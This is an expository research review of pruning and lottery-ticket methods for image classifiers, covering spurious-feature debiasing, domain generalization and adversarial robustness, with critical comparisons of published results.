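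Fine detail doesn't fully explain the ticket results either. Robust tickets did better than natural ones on Aircraft, Cars and Flowers, where fine detail matters. But Fu and colleagues chose the attack strength separately for each task, which would have reduced the harm from lost detail. Their natural tickets did better on SUN397, where Salman and colleagues' dense robust network had been 2.8 points ahead, so pruning or the choice of ResNet-18 may have changed the outcome there.

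Interest in tickets has declined since these comparisons. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that Frankle now doubts people should work on lottery tickets as a research area. Work on robust fine-tuning continues. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) benchmarks pretrained models with training settings optimized for each configuration, unlike earlier robustness benchmarks. A comparable test for tickets would pretrain at several attack strengths and try every strength on every dataset, to separate the effect of distance from that of attack strength.

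## Can pruning remove a network's reliance on misleading features?

Pruning can make a network rely less on a misleading feature, but finding the mask usually requires some information about which feature is misleading. This information may be a few images that break the misleading pattern, or labels recording where each image came from. In the experiments that separate the two effects, this information accounted for more than half of the gain and pruning for the rest.

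In a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, the digit task with misleading colors, 99% of the training images follow a color code, with nearly all the 3s green and nearly all the 7s blue. If the colors are random at test time, a network that uses only color is right about one time in ten. The remaining 1% of training images, such as a blue 3, are minority examples, the only ones that penalize a network for relying on color.

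### Does a biased network contain an unbiased one?

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, proposed that a network trained on data with misleading features still contains a subnetwork that uses the reliable feature. Their functional lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network contains a subnetwork that outperforms the whole network when the distribution changes. An ordinary winning ticket only has to match the dense network on clean data.

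The idea came from a linear classifier with one reliable input and many misleading ones, which together can outweigh it. With enough misleading inputs, a classifier that drops them does about as well on the training distribution as one that keeps them, and better once they no longer correlate with the label.

To find such a subnetwork in a deep network, they gave every weight a score s and set its mask entry to:

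m = σ((s + g) / τ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, g is random noise redrawn at each step, and τ is a temperature. A low temperature pushes m close to 0 or 1. Unlike a hard cutoff, this formula has a useful gradient, so training can raise the scores of helpful weights and lower the rest.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ten-class colored digits and then searched it for a mask, using data with the same distribution as the test set. The search found a subnetwork that recognized digits well, even though the dense network relied on color. But color no longer predicted the digit in the search data, so the search used the information that the original training lacked.

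Searching for a mask is also itself a form of training. Edge-popup finds accurate subnetworks in networks with random weights, so finding a good mask doesn't prove that the biased network had already learned the shapes. Running the same search on an untrained copy would show how much the biased training contributed.

Their practical method, modular risk minimization (MRM), has three steps:

1. Train the dense network on the biased data.
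2. Hold its weights fixed and learn a mask, with a penalty that favors removing weights.
3. Return the surviving weights to their initial values and retrain them.

An "oracle" version uses extra information about the test domain in step 2. Zhang and colleagues report that the structure it finds works however color relates to digit.

Later tests of MRM without that information were discouraging. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested it on two-part images in which the misleading part predicted the training label perfectly, and the subnetworks did no better than chance. The dense network had learned to ignore the reliable part entirely, so there was probably no useful subnetwork to find. *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution* (2022) added mask regularizers to ordinary training on colored digits and raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2%. Invariant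 risk minimization, which compares several training environments, produced a gain about ten times as large, reaching 67.7% without the regularizers, and adding them raised this to 71.9%.

### Why biased data mislead the search

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analyzed the failure in a linear classifier. One reliable input always equals the label, and each of many misleading inputs equals it with probability p during training. At test time that probability is one half. The mask keeps the reliable weight with probability π and the misleading weight i with probability πᵢ, and αᵢ is the size of that misleading weight relative to the reliable one. Their bounds are:

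training error ≤ 2 exp(−2(π + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4 Σ αᵢ² + 1))

test error ≤ 2 exp(−2π² / (4 Σ αᵢ² + 1))

If p is above one half, keeping misleading weights lowers the training bound but not the test bound. A search on biased data may therefore keep them.

Adding counterexamples lowers the factor 2p − 1. If a share φ of the data has its misleading inputs reversed, the factor becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1, which reaches zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p), or about 47% counterexamples for p = 0.95. The misleading inputs then carry no information about the label, and the two bounds coincide.

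The argument explains the incentive well, but it compares two upper bounds, and a gap between them doesn't establish a gap between the errors themselves. The test bound is also above 100% unless Σ αᵢ² is less than about 0.47. Because that bound doesn't contain πᵢ, it can't show that removing misleading weights helps.

### Learning from minority examples

Real datasets rarely come with labels for minority examples, so Park and colleagues guess which images they are. Their method, debiased contrastive weight pruning, works as follows:

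1. Train a separate network with a loss that emphasizes easy images, so that it leans heavily on the shortcut. Treat the training images it gets wrong as minority examples.
2. Train the main network normally, freeze it, and learn a keep probability for every weight. Count minority examples more heavily in the loss, and add a contrastive term that pulls them toward the network's internal representations of other images in the same class.
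3. Remove the weights with a keep probability below one half, and fine-tune the others with the same losses.

The table shows accuracy on colored digits when color no longer predicts the digit. DisEnt is a dense method that also works without bias labels.

| Minority examples in training | Ordinary training | MRM | DisEnt | Contrastive weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62.36% | 60.98% | 86.74% | 93.41% |
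| 1% | 81.73% | 80.42% | 93.15% | 95.98% |
| 2% | 89.33% | 89.31% | 95.15% | 97.16% |
| 5% | 95.22% | 95.23% | 96.76% | 98.02% |

MRM barely differs from ordinary training. Both pruning methods learn a mask over a trained network, but only the second treats minority examples differently.

A separate experiment shows how much each ingredient contributes. It used 1% minority examples and a weaker optimizer, which lowered all the scores.

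| Loss | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.10% | 50.29% |
| Extra weight on minority examples | 73.20% | 84.79% |
| Extra weight and contrastive term | 79.28% | 87.96% |

Giving minority examples extra weight added 30 points without any pruning. Pruning added 7 to 12 points, depending on the loss. Even the 50.29% network benefited from the extra weight, because the search for its mask used it and only the retraining used the ordinary loss.

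Pruning mattered more on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a misleading clue to hair color. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 47.0% with ordinary training, 67.9% with the new losses alone, and 79.3% with the losses and pruning together. Average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.5%. Park and colleagues suggest that a dense network can memorize a few minority examples, and that drawing a new random mask at every training step makes this harder.

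These subnetworks are not winning tickets in the usual sense, because fine-tuning the trained weights gave a larger gain than resetting the surviving weights to their initial values.

The method needs no bias labels, but it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the reliable feature. If it isn't, the first network's mistakes will mostly be ordinary hard images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of corruption predicts the class during training, 86% of the selected images were minority examples. On a set of biased face photographs, only 31% were. Park and colleagues also used information about the shift in the face experiment, because they selected the model with the best accuracy on balanced data.

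*SFP* (2023) makes the related assumption that training images with misleading features tend to have a lower loss. It uses the loss to identify those features and removes the network branches that depend on them. This requires no test-domain data, but it could penalize a reliable feature that is easy to learn.

#### Keeping the trained weights unchanged

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) returned to the original question of whether an ordinarily trained network already contains an unbiased subnetwork. Their method, BISE, removes whole neurons or filters from such a network without changing the remaining weights. It normally requires a bias label, such as the background color, for each training image.

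The search uses those labels to weight each combination of class and bias so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. With ten classes and 99% of images following the color code, an image that breaks the code gets a weight of 90, and one that follows it gets about 0.1. The search also uses the labels in a second loss term, which discourages the subnetwork from keeping information about the bias. An auxiliary classifier is used to detect that information in the subnetwork's internal representation.

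On digits with colored backgrounds, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 88.9% to 96.1% when 99% of the training images followed the color code, and from 66.1% to 90.8% when 99.7% did. In the 99% case, a mask learned without the reweighting or the second term achieved 91.9%. Adding only the reweighting raised this to 96.0%, while the second term mostly made the network sparser. The mask therefore accounts for about three points of the seven-point gain, and the bias labels account for about four.

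Even the three points may come partly from knowledge of the shift, because De Moura Matos and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to pick the best mask. Using the last mask instead lowered the score by only 0.4 points on the digits with 99% bias, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on a test of toxic comments from 80.4% to 67.9%.

The search also has limits that more labels might not fix. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, when at least 99% of the training images were biased, the unmodified subnetworks were no better than the original network. With two misleading colors at once, average accuracy across groups rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning raised it to 70.6%, which suggests that the frozen network didn't contain a good enough subnetwork.

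Gains of this size don't require pruning. With 99.7% bias, a dense network trained with a method that balances the groups reached 97.3% accuracy on the colored-background digits, compared with 95.9% for BISE after fine-tuning.

### Comparing several environments

Sometimes nobody knows which feature is misleading, but the training data come from several known sources. A feature that predicts the label in only some of those sources is suspect.

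EVIL, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets*, uses the removed weights as well as the kept ones. The kept weights learn to predict the class, while the removed weights learn to predict which environment an image came from. At regular intervals, the method exchanges some weights between the two groups:

- Kept weights with the smallest gradients on the class task leave the subnetwork.
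- Removed weights with the smallest gradients on the environment task join it.

The number of weights exchanged shrinks as training proceeds. The reasoning is that a weight responding strongly to the environment probably encodes something specific to it, such as a painting style.

Huang and colleagues also found that the gradients of the weights MRM kept varied across environments almost as much as those of the weights it removed, so MRM did little to separate stable weights from unstable ones. EVIL separated them more clearly and outperformed ordinary training by an average of 2.4% on DomainBed, a collection of tests on unseen domains.

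Ordinary training doesn't use environment labels, so that comparison combines the effect of the mask with the effect of the labels. A dense network trained with the same environment task would be a fairer baseline. The method also assumes that each weight is either helpful or harmful, but a weight that detects outlines could both help recognize a dog and reveal that the image is a sketch.

#### Domain-Aware Pruning

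Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, freeze a trained ResNet-50 and learn only the mask. For each weight, they check whether the K training domains would push it in the same direction. If gₘ and gₙ are its gradients in domains m and n, its sensitivity score is:

S = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ), summed over all pairs of domains

A score of −1 means that all the domains agree. The method subtracts a multiple of S from the weight's learned keep score, which protects weights on which the domains agree and makes the others easier to remove. Most of the experiments used three domains (K = 3), so at least one pair had to agree and the score could not exceed 1/3. The rule therefore protects shared weights more strongly than it penalizes conflicting ones.

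PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and OfficeHome contains 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles. The network trains on all but one of these styles, or domains, and is tested on the remaining one. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over the choice of domain. For the last column, the researchers chose the stopping point using held-out images from the training domains.

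| Benchmark | Dense | 20% sparsity | 40% sparsity | 80% sparsity | Chosen on training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 46.4% | 47.1% |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | 44.5% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 43.9% |

At 40% sparsity, accuracy rose by about two points on PACS and OfficeHome but fell by three on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera images. The paper describes the 20% network as the best of all methods on TerraIncognita, although its own dense network scored a point higher. It also states that networks at 80% sparsity keep over 98% of the dense network's accuracy. That holds for PACS and DomainNet, but the average over all five benchmarks is below 95%.

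The last column matters most to someone with no images from the new domain. Accuracy on the training domains stayed high throughout, so it was a poor guide to when to stop pruning. The chosen networks had between 63% and 79% of their weights removed, and they lost 3.5 points on OfficeHome and 7.1 on TerraIncognita. Fixing the sparsity at 20% in advance would have been safer, but the average gain was only 0.2 points.

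The baselines also differ between comparisons. In a second comparison, the dense PACS network scores 84.4% instead of 85.7%, which raises the gain at 40% sparsity from 2.1 points to 3.4. When Sazdar and colleagues applied their method to a network trained with CORAL, which aligns features across domains, accuracy on OfficeHome rose from 65.4% to 68.7%. But dense CORAL scores 68.6% in their main comparison, so pruning may only have made up for a weak starting network.

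Removing the sensitivity score made almost no difference at low sparsity but clearly hurt performance at high sparsity. The gains over the dense network at 20% and 40% sparsity therefore seem to come from learning a mask on data from several domains, not from measuring which weights the domains affect differently. At high sparsity, the score mainly limits the drop in performance.

#### Attack tests

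Sazdar and colleagues also attacked the dense network and the 80% sparse one, neither of which had adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on the unseen domains under PGD with 5 or 10 steps.

| Attack limit ε | PACS, dense | PACS, sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% |
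| 1/255 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 4/255 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The sparse network was much more robust to weak attacks, but both networks failed almost completely at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. PGD reduced the sparse network's accuracy more than single-step FGSM did, which is mild evidence that the gradients are informative. However, PGD ran for only ten steps, and the tests didn't include AutoAttack.

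Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights sensitive to the domain are also the ones attackers exploit. Testing this would require attacking a network pruned to the same sparsity with a mask learned without the sensitivity score.

### A different mask for each condition

A network can keep a separate mask for each condition instead of removing whatever changes between conditions. *Routing the Lottery* (Stefański, Presta and Byra, 2026) divides the data by class, cluster or recording environment and runs iterative magnitude pruning on each part from the same initial weights. It then retrains the subnetworks together on one shared set of weights, and each batch updates only the weights kept by the mask for its part of the data.

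On CIFAR-10, with one mask per class, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) was 78.1% at 25% sparsity, higher than with a single shared mask. But choosing the mask requires already knowing the image's class, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. Stefański and colleagues call this an idealized setting and treat it as an upper bound on the benefit of specialization.

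Their speech experiment is more realistic, since a device may well be able to detect whether it is indoors, outdoors or on a train. Three scene-specific masks removed background noise better than either one shared mask or three separately pruned networks. The separate networks also used the scene labels, so the labels can't fully explain the masks' advantage. Sharing weights probably lets each subnetwork benefit from speech recorded in the other scenes.

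This method requires more knowledge at test time than the others, because something has to identify the condition before the network can choose a mask. It has no mask for conditions absent from training. A subnetwork can also learn a shortcut within its own condition. For example, if every indoor recording of one speaker contained the same humming fan, the indoor mask could still rely on the fan.

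## Do winning tickets exist under adversarial training?

Winning tickets exist under adversarial training if the network is large enough. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained tickets have matched the dense networks they came from in clean and robust accuracy with 80% to 90% of the weights removed. The robustness seems to come from training the surviving weights on attacked images, since masks from ordinary training work about as well as masks from adversarial training. Sparse networks also lose less robustness late in training than dense ones, though stopping a dense network early brings most of the same benefit. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and use small images.

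### Ordinary tickets under attack

Dense networks trained only on clean images have almost no adversarial robustness, so tickets trained the same way have almost none to lose. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets of five widths on clean CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy ranged from 84.23% for the narrowest to 94.80% for the widest, and PGD with ε = 8/255 reduced all five to 0.00%. In a master's thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, Gilles (2020) cites 0.3% accuracy under attack for a ResNet-20 with 92.7% clean accuracy, and 3.5% for a version ten times as wide.

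Pruning alone does little to protect a network against strong adversarial attacks. The sparse network that Sazdar and colleagues tested was more accurate than its dense counterpart under weak attacks, but both scored below 5% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Similar scores that close to zero are little evidence that pruning preserves robustness. A useful comparison needs a dense network that is already somewhat robust, which in practice means one trained adversarially.

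### Why the early results conflicted

In 2018, Yiwen Guo and colleagues argued that a suitably sparse network should be harder to attack. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) explains their reasoning. An attack changes the prediction once any other class's score overtakes the predicted class's score. Weights closer to zero limit how fast the predicted class's lead can shrink as the image changes, so the attacker may need to change the image more.

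Ye and colleagues came to the seemingly opposite conclusion that robustness requires a large network. When they adversarially trained dense networks, a full-size ResNet-18 had 49.31% robust accuracy, while one with a sixteenth as many filters in each layer had 34.40%.

The results of Guo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues can both be right because they measured robustness differently. Guo and colleagues studied ordinarily trained networks and measured how large a change an attacker needs. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy under changes of a fixed size. If sparsity raised the necessary change from 1/255 to 2/255, the network would be harder to attack, but its accuracy at 8/255 would still be zero.

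Ye and colleagues also found that a small network can be robust if it starts out large. They halved the width of every layer in ResNet-18 during adversarial training, which removes about three-quarters of the weights. The resulting network had 81.83% clean and 48.00% robust accuracy, compared with 82.71% and 49.31% for the full network and 77.26% and 47.28% for a network of the smaller size trained from scratch. A winning ticket trains without this gradual reduction because it is sparse from the start.

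#### A failed search for tickets

Ye and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave a narrower copy of a small convolutional network the matching initial weights from the original, then adversarially trained the copy. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 0.3. Widths are relative to the smallest network.

| Dense width | Dense network | Narrowed to 8 | Narrowed to 4 | Narrowed to 2 | Narrowed to 1 |
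|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.02 / 94.65 | 98.96 / 95.49 | 98.42 / 91.63 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | – | 98.64 / 94.66 | 97.36 / 90.19 | 11.35 / 11.35 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | – | – | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 |

A network that gives the same answer for every image scores 11.35%. Ye and colleagues concluded from such failures that the lottery ticket hypothesis does not apply to adversarial training.

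But their table also contains successes. The network narrowed from 16 to 8 scored only 0.06 points below its dense network on clean images and 0.84 points above it under attack. The network narrowed from 8 to 4 scored 0.21 points below its dense network on clean images and 1.15 points above it under attack. By most definitions, both are winning tickets at about 75% sparsity.

Later researchers offered three explanations for the failures:

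- Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, blamed the size of the network. They reproduced the failure with a small convolutional network at 80% sparsity, then found tickets on the same digits with VGG-16.
- Wang and colleagues blamed the removal of an equal share of every layer, which can turn small layers into bottlenecks.
- Gilles pointed out that the search reset the weights to their initial values instead of their values early in training.

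Network size is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The wider copies succeeded even though they were also pruned by the same proportion in every layer and started from their initial weights. Rewinding to early weights can't be essential, because Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all found tickets without it. Luck also matters in very small networks. The copy narrowed from width 8 to width 2 trained well, but the one narrowed from 16 to 2 did not. In a separate test of the smallest network, Ye and colleagues found that only two combinations of optimizer and random initialization worked, each in one run out of ten.

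### Pruning under attack, round by round

Adversarial iterative magnitude pruning changes only the training step of the usual search, leaving pruning and resetting as they were. In each round, Wang and colleagues train the network on adversarial examples, generating new ones as the weights change. After the last round, the ticket is adversarially trained to completion. The attack therefore influences the mask as well as the final weights. It also slows the search. Gilles notes that an attack with n steps makes each training step take n times as long. With a ten-step attack, eleven full rounds would take about as long as 110 ordinary training runs.

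In *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues (2019) used a network small enough to make a full search practical. It was a fully connected network with two hidden layers and 266,200 weights, trained to classify either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights from the hidden layers and 10% from the output layer, leaving about 1.2% of the weights after 20 rounds. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images attacked with FGSM or ten-step PGD at ε = 0.3. They compared resetting the weights to θ₀, drawing new random weights, and continuing to train without a reset.

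Cosentino and colleagues reported that the search finds sparse, robust networks, but in a later comparison a ticket found this way was much less robust than a dense network. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) lists the ticket, at 48.7% sparsity, with 98.07% clean and 60.14% robust accuracy, compared with 98.96% and 91.1% for the dense network. Removing half the weights of such an oversized network is unlikely to lower robust accuracy by 31 points by itself. The dense network was probably more robust than the one Cosentino and colleagues pruned, since they trained partly on clean images.

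#### Tickets on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues searched with much less computation by training for only one epoch before each round of pruning. They trained with ten-step PGD and tested with 100 steps, both at ε = 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.84 / 49.40 | 78.57 / 44.68 |
| 30% | 84.29 / 45.54 | 80.90 / 45.58 |
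| 60% | 84.03 / 47.99 | 80.05 / 45.56 |
| 80% | 81.41 / 48.19 | 79.30 / 45.16 |
| 90% | 70.29 / 47.36 | 78.87 / 45.15 |
| 95% | 70.29 / 39.35 | 68.48 / 40.10 |

The VGG16 ticket matched its dense network at 90% sparsity, both on clean images and under attack. The ResNet-18 result is weaker. Wang and colleagues saw no noticeable loss at 80% sparsity, but the ticket trailed its dense network by 1.4 points on clean images and 1.2 points under attack. Both gaps exceed the half-point margin that Ma and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10.

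The ResNet-18 figures are also uneven. Robust accuracy is lower at 30% sparsity than at 80%, perhaps because Wang and colleagues report the point in training where the sum of clean and robust accuracy is highest, and similar sums can come from different combinations of the two. They report the same clean accuracy, 70.29%, at both 90% and 95% sparsity, which may be a copying error. A ResNet-18 that they pruned to 90% sparsity in one step and retrained from its trained weights had 83.89% clean accuracy and 47.09% robust accuracy.

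They also put the trained ticket's weights back into the dense network, reset the removed weights to their initial values, and continued adversarial training. The best of these dense VGG16s reached 81.36% clean and 47.54% robust accuracy, both about three points above the original. A period of sparse training can therefore help even if the finished network is dense. They attribute the gain to weights that lie closer to zero.

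### Finding the mask with a weaker attack

Li and colleagues asked whether the search needs a strong attack. They trained a dense network with single-step FGSM, removed the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to θ₀, and retrained with ten-step PGD. Using a low learning rate in the search and at the start of retraining made the tickets learn unusually fast.

The dense network trained with FGSM classified 89% of FGSM examples correctly but only 0.4% of 20-step PGD examples. Its ticket still became robust after retraining with PGD, and did about as well as a ticket from a PGD-trained network. The ticket can't have inherited this robustness from the dense network, which had almost none against PGD.

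On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 ticket trained for 80 epochs had 77.60% clean and 45.20% robust accuracy, compared with 77.21% and 44.78% for the dense network after 100 epochs. The next table shows results for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network. The C&W attack is another strong iterative method.

| | Dense, 100 epochs | Ticket, 40 epochs | Ticket, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.21% | 87.72% | 87.35% |
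| PGD, 20 steps | 50.07% | 50.37% | 49.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.32% | 49.28% | 49.11% |
| C&W | 50.46% | 50.92% | 50.37% |
| Total time, including the search | 37.4 hours | 19.3 hours | 42.4 hours |

Li and colleagues report that the ticket cut training time by up to 49%, although their timings give 48%. The ticket saved time only because it trained for fewer epochs. An epoch took about 1,350 seconds for both the dense network and the ticket, because ordinary hardware still performs the multiplications by zero.

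The table therefore needs a dense network trained for 40 epochs as a comparison, but it doesn't include one. Dense networks often reach their best robust accuracy well before the end of adversarial training, so stopping earlier may have saved some of the same time without a ticket. With the search included, a ticket trained for all 100 epochs took 13% longer than the dense network.

The ticket and the dense network also shared many weaknesses. The 40-epoch ticket correctly classified 58.16% of the examples made to fool the dense network, well below its clean accuracy of 87.72%.

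### Do robust tickets need more weights?

Wang and colleagues thought that winning tickets exist under adversarial training. They note that their adversarial tickets stayed accurate only up to 80% sparsity, while tickets in Frankle and Carbin's ordinary training did so up to about 88% for ResNet-18 and 92% for a VGG network. They suggest that a robust network needs more weights because it must draw more complicated boundaries between classes.

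But their VGG16 ticket still matched at 90% sparsity, so the gap for that architecture is about two percentage points. The figures for ordinary training also come from another group's experiments, which used different training settings.

Gilles compared training with and without adversarial examples in one set of experiments, using ResNet-20 and a version eight times as wide. He rewound the surviving weights to an early point in training, varied the number of PGD steps, and compared each ticket with a random mask applied at the same point. He found tickets with up to 96% of the weights removed. For each architecture, the smallest ticket was about the same size with either kind of training.

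This evidence is stronger, but it doesn't establish how many weights robustness takes, because a ticket only has to match its own dense network. Adversarial training benefits more from a large network than ordinary training does, so a ticket from a small dense network has a lower robust accuracy to match. Someone who wants a particular robust accuracy may still need to start with a larger network. Very small networks are the exception to Gilles's finding, since they can fail to train under attack at sizes that work well on clean images.

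*Unveiling Adversarially Robust Graph Lottery Tickets* (2024) extends the idea from images to networks that process graphs. Its method prunes both the graph's connections and the network's weights, and the resulting tickets stay competitive when an attacker has tampered with the graph before training.

### Robust overfitting

A few extra epochs usually do little harm in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they can make the network easier to attack on new images, even as it keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

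In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked at 51.10% and fell to 43.61% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline. Robust accuracy was 38.82 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

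The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Chen and colleagues instead tried sparsity, reasoning that a network with fewer weights can memorize less.

#### A fixed mask and a changing one

Robust Bird looks for a mask in the first epochs of ordinary training. After each epoch, it records which weights magnitude pruning would remove. Once the recent masks barely differ from one another, it stops, fixes the mask, and begins adversarial training. This avoids training the dense network to the end or attacking it.

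Flying Bird starts from a random mask and uses RigL's rule to remove and grow connections every 2,000 steps during adversarial training. The share of connections it replaces starts at 50% and shrinks over time.

A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It removes more weights if the gap between training and test robustness has widened in most of the last five epochs, and adds more if the validation loss has stopped changing.

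The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the version that early stopping would keep, and the gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images.

| Network | Sparsity | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 81.15% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 78.46% | 50.18% | 46.10% | 23.37 |
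| Flying Bird | 80% | 80.55% | 51.62% | 46.37% | 28.90 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 80.74% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 77.96% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 79.62% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 79.95% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 |
| Random mask | 90% | 75.25% | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 |
| Random mask, planned layer shares | 90% | 81.06% | 49.74% | 48.05% | 15.95 |
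| Small dense network | Same size as 90% | 77.13% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 |

At the end of training, every sparse network was more robust than the dense one, by up to 5.7 points. With early stopping, the largest advantage was 0.6 points, and at 90% sparsity the dense network was slightly more robust. Sparsity here gives much the same robustness benefit as early stopping, and it also makes the network smaller.

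A smaller gap between training and test robustness does not necessarily mean a more robust network. The small dense network had the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest peak robustness. If the gaps describe the end of training, the dense network resisted attacks on about 82% of its training images and the 90% Flying Bird+ network on about 64%. About 18 of the 23.7 points by which the gap shrank therefore came from lower robustness on the training images, and fewer than six came from higher robustness on the test images.

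The advantage of the fixed mask is doubtful. At 90% sparsity, Robust Bird did worse than a mask that was random except for the share of weights kept in each layer. Most of the advantage of Kim's clean-trained tickets on clean images also came from how they divided weights among the layers. On VGG-16, Robust Bird didn't prevent robust overfitting either. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.0 points, compared with 5.6 for the dense network.

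Flying Bird+ was more consistent. On CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, it ended training with 23.37% robust accuracy, compared with 19.62% for the dense network, though the dense network's peak was slightly higher (26.93% against 26.66%). The improvements remained when Chen and colleagues tested their methods with AutoAttack and with examples made to fool other networks, so misleading gradients probably don't explain them.

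By one estimate, Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity needs 91% fewer arithmetic operations for training. Li and colleagues' timings suggest that this reduction would save little time on ordinary hardware.

#### Does the mask need to see an attack?

Chen and colleagues compared Robust Bird masks from ordinary, FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-100. At 90% and 95% sparsity, the masks from ordinary training gave the highest robust accuracy, by up to 1.27 points. Similarly, adversarial training between pruning rounds gave Chen and colleagues' double-win tickets no higher sparsity than ordinary training did.

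Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) found, however, that pruning rules designed for ordinary training do poorly with robust training, and they used the robust training objective to choose which weights to remove. Their method, HYDRA, fine-tunes the weights of a network that is already robust, so removing the wrong ones destroys some of that robustness. A ticket restarts from early weights, which have little robustness to lose, and this may be why its mask matters less.

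### Matching the dense network's training

Shi and colleagues took a more theoretical approach. They reasoned that a sparse network should end up as robust as the dense network if its outputs change in the same way throughout adversarial training. Before any training, they looked for a mask that would produce such a network, and called the result an adversarial winning ticket.

Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how a small training step on one image changes the network's output on another. For images X and X′, it is:

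Θ(X, X′) = ∇_θ f(X) · ∇_θ f(X′)ᵀ

Adversarial training updates the weights using attacked images X̃, but those updates also change the outputs on the clean images X. For N training images with labels Y, learning rate η and squared loss, the clean outputs change at the rate:

df(X)/dt = −(η/N) · Θ(X, X̃) · (f(X̃) − Y)

Two things determine this rate, the kernel between clean and attacked images and the outputs on attacked images. Shi and colleagues therefore choose the mask that brings both as close as possible to the dense network's at the start of training:

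min over m of (1/N) ‖f(X̃) − fₛ(X̃ₛ)‖² + (γ²/N²) ‖Θ(X, X̃) − Θₛ(X, X̃ₛ)‖²

The subscript s marks the sparse network, which has its own adversarial examples, and γ sets the importance of the kernel. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, the algorithm trains a temporary set of weights on this objective and regularly updates the mask to keep the largest weights. It then discards the temporary weights, returns to θ₀, and starts adversarial training.

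#### What the theorem proves

Let α² be the lowest value the search achieves. The theorem states that at every step up to a stopping time T, the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the training images satisfies:

average of ‖f(x) − fₛ(x)‖² ≤ 4(α + 4Cε)²

C limits how sharply the outputs can change when the image changes. The proof has three parts:

1. An attack of size ε can move either network's output by at most 2Cε.
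2. Before training, the outputs on attacked images differ by at most α on average. Moving from attacked to clean images adds at most 2Cε for each network, for a total of α + 4Cε.
3. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training. With a small enough learning rate, each step adds at most 1/T of the starting difference, so the difference at most doubles in T steps. Squaring it gives the bound.

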